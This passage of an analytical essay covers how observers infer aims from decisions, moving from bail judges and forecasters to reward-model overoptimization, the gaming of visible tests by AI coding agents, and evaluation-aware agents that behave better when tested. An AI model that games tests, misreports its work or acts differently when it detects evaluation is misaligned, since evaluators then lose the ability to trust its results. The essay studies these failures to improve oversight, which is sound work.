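Kleinberg and colleagues call this a dominance argument, because they don't need to know how judges weigh jail against missed court dates. The algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% or the number of people in jail by about 42%, and at a jailing rate in between, it would beat the judges on both measures. It also outperformed each of the 25 judges with the most cases.

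The simulation's weak point is its assumption that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Nobody knows whether this is true, and judges may have noticed warning signs that the records omit, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers therefore tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The reduction in failures was still 58% as large as in the original simulation, because most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and the records show how those people behaved.

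### Omitted payoff bias

The judges could still be choosing well if they care about something the algorithm ignores. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and it is why they studied bail instead of sentencing. A sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. An algorithm could therefore predict reoffending better than a judge without showing that the judge had chosen the wrong sentence.

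"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" tests several other aims that bail judges might have. Judges might be trying to protect the public, even though the law tells them not to consider that. With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm would have reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%, even though it was trained to predict only failure to appear. Judges might also care about racial equity. The algorithm would have slightly raised the share of jailed defendants who were black or Hispanic, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but a version that jailed no more people from either group than the judges did kept almost all of its gain over them. Finally, judges might release risky defendants when the jails are full, but holding the algorithm to the judges' actual release rate in each three-month period made little difference.

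The data did not cover other possible aims, such as letting people keep their jobs or care for their families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which 8 of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions of risk. Those judges' decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers reason that judges who were already achieving what they wanted would not have changed their behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a judge might follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame if a released defendant disappears.

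The researchers also tested whether judges made good use of information that only they could see. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, then simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely a judge would be to release them. This did better than the judges' actual decisions. So when judges departed from their usual pattern, they tended to make outcomes worse, whereas useful private information would have made them better. But a judge who made exceptions out of sympathy for defendants' families would produce the same result.

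Sometimes a decision looks odd because the records are wrong or incomplete. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, examined judges' written justifications in cases that did not fit its model. Some forms had two incompatible kinds of bail ticked. Other records left out crimes committed in another county. In one case, the judge knew that the defendant had been in custody elsewhere and took this into account. An observer with only the database could have read any of these decisions as a mistake or as a sign of an unusual aim.

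### The exclusion restriction

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out what an observer has to assume before concluding that a judge has made a mistake. Without such assumptions, a competent judge could have produced any pattern of decisions. The judge may accept a different level of risk for each kind of defendant, or may have had perfect private information, so that everyone the judge jailed really would have failed to appear in court. The observer needs an assumption to rule out each explanation.

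An exclusion restriction assumes that some of a defendant's characteristics affect the judge's beliefs but not the judge's aims. An apparent mistake then can't be explained by aims that vary with those characteristics. For instance, a judge may be harsher towards one race or age group, but may care about a defendant's missed court dates only because they help predict whether the defendant will miss another.

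Rambachan blocks the second by comparing judges who see similar defendants. Take defendants of one race and age who have never missed a court date. Suppose lenient judges release 95% of them, and 6% of the whole group are released and then fail to appear. Even if the other 5% would all have failed to appear, the failure rate for the group can't exceed 11%. Now suppose a stricter judge jails 20% of similar defendants, and 4% of the group are released and fail to appear. The jailed defendants can account for at most the remaining 7 points, so at most 7/20, or 35%, of them would have failed to appear.

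Suppose the stricter judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age who have missed many court dates, and half of them fail to appear. A competent judge jails anyone whose risk is above some threshold. Everyone released must be at or below that threshold, so it can't be lower than 50%. Everyone jailed must be at or above it, so it can't be higher than 35%. No threshold meets both conditions. Private information can't explain these decisions, because however the judge uses it to sort people within each group, the average risk of those released must be no higher than the threshold and the average risk of those jailed no lower. Rambachan calls this kind of error a misranking.

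In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in New York City, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. The draft sorts defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and tries four versions of the exclusion restriction:

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who fail the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
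| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures are cautious lower limits that allow for false alarms when testing many judges. Without that correction, the range is 48% to 56%. The headline result that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes therefore means at least five of these 25. The others may make mistakes that the test is too weak to detect. Letting more characteristics affect a judge's aims should make the judge's decisions easier to explain, so the rise to 32% in the last row presumably comes from that version's different grouping of defendants.

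For every judge with misrankings, the largest involved defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. Where the data were informative, these judges acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they are.

If the exclusion restriction is wrong, a judge can fail the test without making any mistake. In the example, a threshold of 50% means the judge considers a missed court date and a needless detention equally bad. A threshold of 35% means the judge considers a missed court date 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, times as bad as a needless detention. A judge could sincerely favor the 50% threshold for people with many past missed dates and the 35% threshold for people with none, perhaps believing that jail does more harm to people whose lives are already unstable. The test can't distinguish this judge from one who misjudges the risk. Trying different restrictions helps, but none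 of Rambachan's four versions allows past missed dates to affect the judge's aims.

This distinction affects what to do about such judges. Rambachan simulated an algorithm that replaced the judges who had failed the test, but only for decisions at the extremes of risk. On a cautious measure of welfare, the algorithm did at least as well as the judges under every simulated weighting of missed court dates against needless detentions, and up to 20% better under some. An algorithm that took over every decision could do up to 25% worse. In the middle of the risk range, the judges' choices were consistent with competent decision-making, and the judges may have had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

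Agent 1 picks the H patch in only 8% of conflict cases. To study why, an evaluator could use an exclusion restriction, such as the assumption that the programming language affects how well Agent 1 can tell whether code works but not how strongly it aims for working code. Suppose Agent 1 picked the H patch in 25% of conflict cases in one language and 1% in another. Under this assumption, the difference would come from what the agent knew. But if its developers had rewarded it for passing hidden tests only in the first language, it might have acquired a different aim in each language, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the difference to knowledge.

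### Recovering a forecaster's costs

A forecaster whose predictions are usually too high may be making a mistake or may be aiming high on purpose. A hospital manager, for example, may overestimate the demand for beds because running out is worse than having a few empty. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) start by assuming that the forecaster is competent, then work out how the forecaster would have to weigh overprediction against underprediction for the forecasts to be the best available.

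In the simplest version, each unit of underprediction costs α and each unit of overprediction costs 1 − α. Raising the forecast slightly saves α whenever the outcome turns out to be above it, and costs an extra 1 − α whenever the outcome turns out to be below it. At the best forecast, the expected saving and the expected cost are equal:

α · P(outcome above forecast) = (1 − α) · P(outcome below forecast)

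The two probabilities add up to 1, so α equals the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast. If this happens 70% of the time, α is 0.7, and the forecaster treats underprediction as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as overprediction.

The same forecasts can imply opposite attitudes depending on how the loss is assumed to grow with the size of the error. If it grows with the square of the error, large errors matter more, and α equals the share of the total error that comes from overprediction. Suppose outcomes below the forecast miss it by 1 unit on average, and outcomes above it miss by 4 units. Overprediction then contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to the average error, and underprediction contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. This makes α 0.7 / 1.9, or about 0.37, so the forecaster now seems to penalize underprediction only 0.58 times as heavily as overprediction.

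The observer can also test whether the forecaster is competent. If costs are proportional to the error and α is 0.7, outcomes should fall below the forecast 70% of the time in every situation the forecaster could have recognized in advance. If they fall below it 90% of the time in recessions and 50% of the time otherwise, no single α fits. The forecaster is then neglecting what a recession implies, unless recessions change the costs of error. To rule out a change in costs, the observer needs an exclusion restriction like the one for the judges.

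Older tests were based on the assumption that forecasters consider errors in both directions equally bad, and many of the results suggested that forecasters were irrational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that these tests can be unreliable when a forecaster considers errors in one direction even slightly worse, so they can hardly distinguish such a forecaster from an irrational one. Patton and Timmermann show that an observer who doesn't know how bad the forecaster considers each error can still test for mistakes by assuming more about how the outcomes behave.

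In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, Lee and Wang (2025) applied the 2005 method to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Assuming a loss that grows with the square of the error, α was close to 0.5 for national output and prices, which means that forecasters treated overprediction and underprediction about equally. For consumption and investment, they seemed to treat overprediction as worse.

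These estimates depend on what the observer assumes the forecasters knew. Six candidate pieces of information can be combined in 63 ways, and each combination may give a different α. Lee and Wang's main contribution is a procedure for choosing among such combinations. Grolmusz (2023), in a thesis on economic forecasting, also describes a serious identification problem in estimating α by the 2005 method.

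### When the forecaster's target is unknown

People who answer a survey may not be trying to report the number the economist has in mind. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months. Someone might see a 40% chance of $50,000, a 30% chance of $45,000 and a 30% chance of $40,000. The most likely figure (the mode) is $50,000, the median is $45,000 and the mean is $45,500. If people in this position answer $50,000, their earnings will average $4,500 less. An economist who reads the answers as means will conclude that these people are too optimistic, although they correctly reported the most likely outcome.

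Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, found that nearly 4,000 answers to the survey were inconsistent with competent forecasts of the mean or the median, but consistent with competent forecasts of the mode. Answers from younger respondents with below-median incomes did not fit any of the three, or any weighted average of them, so they look more like real mistakes. When someone's expectations are symmetric around a single peak, the mean, median and mode are the same number, so no number of forecasts can show which one the person meant to report.

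Even an observer who knows the target can't infer the costs behind it. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, point out that a forecaster should report the mean under any cost of the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is any smooth function that curves upwards. If φ(y) is y², this is the squared error. If φ(y) is e^y, errors of the same size cost far more when the numbers are high, yet the best forecast is still the mean. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues estimate only which summary of their expectations forecasters report, such as the mean or the 70th percentile, and make no claim about the costs.

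They applied this method to forecasts of US economic growth by Federal Reserve staff and found that the staff tended to exaggerate when they expected extreme results. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the staff's growth forecasts were consistent with competently reporting the mean. The two studies considered different sets of possible targets, and each found one that fit the forecasts.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

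Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse inverse decision theory, which infers how someone weighs two kinds of mistake from a series of yes-or-no decisions. Their opening example is an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who might have a dangerous disease. If the traveller has tested negative and the test is never wrong, no official would impose quarantine, so the decision doesn't show how the official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities may decide differently.

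Another of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is p, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and doing nothing has an expected loss of p(1 − c). Treatment is better when p is greater than c. A doctor who treats patients from a probability of 20% upwards therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment. But if every patient had a probability of either 0% or 100%, the doctor would make the same decisions whatever the value of c.

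Cases close to the doctor's threshold are the most informative. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to 1/(p_c · ε), where ε is the desired precision and p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If such cases are half as common, the observer needs twice as many decisions.

The method can also separate some mistakes from aims. A doctor who ignores a blood test might treat a patient whose risk is really 10% and send home one whose risk is 30%, which looks like a misranking. If the observer recalculates each patient's risk without the blood test, the doctor's decisions should again show a clear threshold. That threshold shows what the doctor wants, and ignoring the test is the mistake. This works if the observer knows what information the doctor ignores or, under further conditions, has only a list of possibilities. In either case,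 the observer must know the true probabilities, which were missing for the jailed defendants in New York.

An evaluator could apply this idea to Agent 1 by controlling what it knows. Suppose Agent 1 must choose between two patches. The first is certain to pass only the hidden tests. The second is certain to fail the hidden tests but has a stated chance s of passing the visible ones. With weights of 3.17 on V and 0.72 on H, Agent 1 should usually pick the second patch once s is above 0.72/3.17, or about 23%. If Agent 1 instead wants working code but can't recognize it, it should pick the first patch for any s, provided it believes the evaluator.

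## Whether a high score shows an aim or a by-product

Agent 1's 71.0% on H is only one point above what an agent that pursued V alone, and did so perfectly, would score, so its success at writing working code may be mostly a side effect. Conflict cases would help show whether it is, but evaluators often have only records of past scores. They can still check how the other scores changed as the agent or its trainers raised one of them.

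### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If someone optimizes a proxy, the proxy should keep rising while the quantity it stood for levels off or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead to mark the better answer in each of many pairs. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate these preferences. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against one of the small models, the proxy, and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

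They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which shows how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score, starting from zero, follows

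best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much the first steps of optimization help, and β how quickly the benefit disappears. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score took longer to fall.

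David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished four ways in which a proxy can fail, which lead to different patterns:

| Type | What goes wrong | What happens to the true score as the proxy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the true score plus random error, so high proxy scores are partly luck | It rises by less than the proxy |
| Extremal | The proxy is a good guide only to ordinary answers | It may rise at first, then level off or fall |
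| Causal | A third factor raises both, as when informative answers are longer and also better | It does not respond if the agent just pads its answers |
| Adversarial | The agent manipulates the proxy | It is hard to predict |

In the regressional case, if the true score and the error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of a proxy gain equals the variance of the true score divided by the sum of both variances. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. This share is never negative, so random error of this kind can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to extremal failure. H lagging behind V is much weaker evidence of a problem than H falling, because noise in V would be enough to cause a lag.

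Even a clear fall in the gold score does not show that the agent wants a high proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score rises and then falls even though the language model never changes and a program outside it does all the selecting. The pattern shows which quantity is being optimized, but the trainers or a search program may be optimizing it instead of the agent.

### When the true score turns down

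Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in 2022. They wanted to know how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons from which the proxy learned. In a simplified model, they prove that

gain in gold score ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

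where σ is the spread of gold scores among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the optimizer may use, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit. If p is 1%, the limit is 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data does not even double it.

The experiments used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and the same range of data. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well, but M and the square root of M fitted much worse.

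The turning point therefore depends on the quality of the proxy and on how hard someone optimizes it. If the visible tests are very good, or training is short, H may still be rising when training ends even though only V was the target. So two rising scores don't show that the agent is pursuing both.

At the other extreme, the true score may never rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early period of training when a high proxy reward goes with real quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found no such period in a model trained for legal reasoning on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The correlation between them was also near zero.

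### Competition for limited effort

Optimizing a proxy can also damage the things it leaves out, because it can use up resources they need. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers value a unit of each equally, but the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, because users have limited attention. They tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

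Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1 and the other two at 7, no quantity can go below zero, and the system raises revenue and engagement together:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers gain, because revenue and engagement had been neglected. After the midpoint they lose, although the proxy score keeps rising. If the system had started at the midpoint, total value would have fallen from the first step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles into a final state, every quantity the proxy omits ends at its minimum. The proof assumes that reducing any omitted quantity frees resources for a measured one.

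Economists had studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Such pay may make teachers work harder, but it may also lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may produce more items but of lower quality, or take poor care of shared machines.

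In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy signals of the results and pays a wage that rises in proportion to each signal. When the burden of working depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, even if the agent responds strongly to incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this helps explain why so many employees receive fixed pay.

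The model is a reason for caution when inferring an agent's values from its results. A teacher whose pupils do very well on tests but write badly may care a great deal about writing and be unable to afford the pay cut that would follow if test scores fell.

### Effective weights

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. An agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several qualities, and extra effort on any one quality brings diminishing returns. It behaves as if it gave quality i the effective weight

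λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation scores that quality
(1 − λ)w_i if it does not

Here w_i is how much the developers value the quality, r_i is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluation. The weight on every unscored quality is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − λ.

The content example shows the effect. Let each amount be the square root of the effort spent on it, with 100 units of effort in all. The agent's best choice is then to make each amount proportional to its effective weight. If all the values of w and r are 1, the result is:

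| λ | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At λ = 0.5, the unscored qualities have already fallen by more than a third, but total value by only 5%. So an overall measure of quality can hide a considerable dependence on the score.

Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the developers' weight. They state that when effort is equally productive everywhere, a scored quality with an index above 1 receives too much effort. This is not always true, because the qualities share a limited amount of effort. Suppose the developers give three qualities a weight of 1 each, but the effective weights are 1.05, 5.5 and 0.5. With square-root returns to effort, the first quality receives only about 3% of the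 effort, when it should receive a third.

They further argue that a single overall score makes matters worse because it compresses many qualities into one number. But the damage depends on which qualities affect the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports. If the score were the developers' own weighted sum of those qualities, an agent that maximized it would do exactly what the developers wanted.

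The paper contains no experiments, but its prediction about tools is easier to test. Each new tool can interact with every existing one. If all pairs matter, evaluators have at least 55 things to check with 10 tools, counting each tool and each pair, and 210 with 20. Unless they expand their checks just as quickly, they will cover a shrinking share, and the same model should do worse on unscored qualities when it has more tools.

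### Estimating dependence on the score

According to Wang and Huang, an observer can estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They don't give a formula, but one follows from the effective weights. The weight on an unscored quality is (1 − λ)w under evaluation and w without it, so

λ = 1 − (weight under evaluation / weight without evaluation)

Suppose the evaluator scores Agent 1 only on V, and the scoring system breaks down for a month. Agent 1 knows this and can still run the visible tests. It now picks the better patch on 95% of ordinary tasks and the V patch in 30% of conflict cases. (These rates are invented.) The maximum entropy calculation gives:

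| | Weight on V | Weight on H |
|---|---|---|
| While V is scored | 3.17 | 0.72 |
| While nothing is scored | 1.05 | 1.90 |

The estimate of λ is 1 − 0.72/1.90, or 0.62. No one had to design an experiment, because the breakdown supplied the comparison.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check. If λ is the same for all unscored qualities, evaluation should also cut Agent 1's weight on readable code by 62%. An evaluator who has recorded readability can test this prediction. A large difference would mean that one number cannot describe the agent's dependence on the score.

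The model also holds total effort fixed, but an agent that works less carefully when nobody keeps score may do worse on everything. If its weight on H fell to 0.50 during the breakdown, the formula would give a λ of −0.44, which has no meaning in the model. A smaller loss of care could produce a plausible λ that is too low.

Effort to improve one quality can also improve another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an unscored quality may "free-ride" on a scored one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Average scores would then make the agent look less dependent on the evaluation than it is.

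Finally, the model assumes that any behaviour that does not depend on the evaluation reflects the developers' wishes. An agent with some third aim would break this assumption. The comparison would still show that evaluation changes the agent's behaviour, but not what the agent pursues when it is not being evaluated.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems use algorithms to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. If the score was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified the patient for a programme offering this extra help.

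At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The scores therefore understated how ill Black patients were. But they were nearly equally accurate about spending for both groups. At the median score, average costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

The algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, so cost is a reasonable proxy for illness. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

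Obermeyer and colleagues already knew the target because they had access to the algorithm's objective, so the pattern of scores only confirmed it. An outsider with the same medical records could have made a good guess at the target. An algorithm trained to predict illness might also have underestimated it in Black patients, for example because their records were less complete, but those errors would have been very unlikely to make the scores match costs in both groups.

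Overall accuracy would have been a much weaker clue. The researchers trained new algorithms in the same way on different targets and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3% for risk:

| Training target | Share of all costs due to the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Both algorithms found expensive patients fairly well, because the two targets usually agree. They differed far more in whom they selected. The difference between Black and White patients separated two quantities that otherwise move together, as the conflict cases did in the coding example.

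A later method, AEquity, helps developers choose a less biased target before they build an algorithm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested it on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. AEquity compares targets the developers are already considering, so it would not by itself identify the target of a finished algorithm.

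### Two versions of Llama 4

Comparing two versions of the same system reduces uncertainty about ability. When Meta introduced its Llama 4 models in 2025, it reported a high position on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public did far worse there.

Since the models were closely related and faced the same kind of voters, the tuning is the most likely reason for the difference. The difference shows that much of the high score came from qualities that appeal to voters in a short chat, but not whether the tuned model was trying to win votes or had just acquired a style that wins them. To find out whether the tuning had harmed anything else, an observer would need both versions' scores on other tasks, such as programming.

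### Faster code for the wrong reason

*ISO-Bench* deals with this uncertainty by examining the work as well as the result. It covers 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models. Each task describes a bottleneck, and a patch counts as fast if it is at least within 5% of the human engineer's result. The benchmark tested four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, both now superseded. Adding up its results for all four gives 216 attempts:

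| | Worked on the right code | Worked on the wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Fast patch | 85 | 15 |
| Slow or broken patch | 98 | 18 |

The 15 fast patches to the wrong code are the "Lucky Wins". Their share was largest for Claude Code on SGLang, at 20% of attempts, although that was only 3 of 15 tasks.

The table also shows that speed reveals little about what an agent was working on. Agents were on target in 85% of the attempts that succeeded and 84% of those that failed. The failures came mostly from poor execution.

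In one of the lucky wins, an agent matched the engineer's speed on the language model Bamba-9B by fixing the dimensions of some data in advance. The patched software produced garbage, and the model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 32% to 0%. The evaluation therefore needed a third metric, accuracy, to show that the speed gain was not a harmless by-product.

Nobody checked the judging model's classifications against human ones. The engineer's patch was also the standard, so an agent that found a different but real bottleneck could have been counted as lucky.

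### Ability, difficulty and contaminated tests

Agents can also get uneven scores for reasons unrelated to their aims, such as being better at one kind of work. Deliberate exploits and unintended failures can produce similar scores, as in the coding tests by Zhao and colleagues. One agent submitted a lookup table as a C compiler, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. On another task, agents wrote a database whose features worked separately but did not share information. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues consider the compiler a deliberate exploit and the database an unintended result of building one feature at a time.

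The compiler example also shows that the pursuit of a score need not come only from the model. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler in favour of the lookup table.

One way to separate ability from aim is to reward the neglected work and see whether it improves. Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined several features to the visible set. The gap between visible and hidden scores on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, so the agents had been able to do much better. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, which suggests that combining the features was too hard for the agents on those tasks.

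Differences in difficulty can produce a gap without any difference in skill or effort. Suppose each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature will pass 90% of the time, but a test that needs three features will pass only 73% of the time. For a weaker agent whose features work 70% of the time, the figures are 70% and 34%. The weaker agent's gap is more than twice as large, although neither agent favours the visible tests. This model can't explain the database, where the problem was in the connections between features. Under the model, features that always work individually would also pass every combined test.

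An evaluator can allow for difficulty by comparing an agent's gap with the gaps of similarly skilled agents on the same tests. An average gap may reflect only the tests' difficulty, but an unusually large one needs further explanation. The comparison fails if all the agents learned to favour visible tests, as they might if their developers trained them in similar ways.

An agent may also score well from memory if a test's questions or answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The tasks in ISO-Bench come from public code changes that the models had probably seen. An agent that remembered the engineer's solution would edit the right code and might well match its speed, so the benchmark would record a true success. On SGLang, three of the four agents often used the engineer's approach and succeeded on at least 80% of tasks, which could reflect either memory or good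 engineering. On vLLM, the agent that most often used the engineer's approach had the lowest rate of true success, so if it was remembering solutions, that was not enough. Tasks written after the models were trained would separate memory from skill.

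## When the agent knows it is being measured

An agent that can recognize a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a coding agent, Agent 3, behaves exactly like Agent 2 when it recognizes a test and like Agent 1 otherwise.

| Agent 3 | Score on V | Score on H | V patch in conflict cases | Weight on V | Weight on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under evaluation | 58.4% | 71.0% | 29% | 0 | 0.90 |
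| In ordinary use | 96.2% | 71.0% | 92% | 3.17 | 0.72 |

An evaluator would conclude that Agent 3 cares only about working code. More test results would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. Checking H in ordinary use wouldn't expose the error either, because Agent 3 scores 71.0% in both settings. But if a customer's tasks were all conflict cases, the evaluator would predict a score of 71% on H and Agent 3 would get 8%.

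Agent 3 doesn't need to recognize every evaluation to hide most of its interest in the visible tests. If it missed one in ten, its V score under evaluation would be 62.2%, and the maximum entropy calculation would give V a weight of 0.21, compared with 3.17 in ordinary use.

### The indistinguishability theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem. It uses four definitions:

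- An evaluation regime is a finite testing procedure, which lets the evaluator see the agent in only some of the interactions it could have.
- A hypothesis θ specifies what the agent would do in every possible interaction, tested or not. It gives a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action a after the history h when the agent also has a clue z about whether this is a test.
- An agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a clue that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The agent doesn't have to think about tests. One that simply does badly without the formatting that tests always use also qualifies.
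- A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis gives every possible set of test results the same probability.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only finitely many histories, that the hypotheses include agents that respond to clues, and that at least two hypotheses agree on every tested history but differ on some untested one. Under these assumptions, no test in the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart.

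The proof writes out the probability of a test transcript h, in which the evaluator sends messages o₁, o₂ and so on, and the agent replies with a₁, a₂ and so on:

P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | test) · Π_i P(o_i | h_{i−1}) · π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) dz

Here h_{i−1} is the transcript before message i. The evaluator's messages don't depend on which hypothesis is true, and the agent gives the same replies under both hypotheses for every clue that can occur in a test. Each factor is therefore the same under both hypotheses, and so is the overall probability. Repeating the test doesn't help, because each repetition has the same probabilities under both hypotheses.

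### What the theorem adds

This result is nearly a tautology. The third condition assumes that two hypotheses agree on the tests and differ elsewhere, and the conclusion is that the tests can't distinguish them. The proof doesn't require the agent to respond to clues, so it also covers an agent that ignores them all but has a strange habit in some untested situation.

Evaluation awareness undermines a common defence of testing, which is that good results should carry over to ordinary tasks because the test tasks are a fair sample of them. Agent 3 could mislead evaluators even if it faced exactly the same tasks in both settings, because it responds to the presence of the test rather than to the task.

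A corollary in the same paper is more useful than the theorem. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely beforehand,

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

The left side is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between what the agent observes, Z, and the setting it is in, R. If the agent's only clue is right 60% of the time, the mutual information is 0.020 and the gap is at most 20 percentage points. Agent 3 picks the V patch in 29% of conflict cases under evaluation and 92% elsewhere. To produce that 63-point gap, it would need a clue that is right more than 80% of the time.

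The corollary implies that evaluators can limit how much an agent changes its behaviour by making tests harder to recognize. But the limit applies to average behaviour. An agent that can guess whether it is being tested with only 50.5% accuracy can still do something one percentage point more often in ordinary tasks than in tests, which is enough to do something disastrous once in every 100 ordinary tasks and never in a test.

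### Two demonstrations

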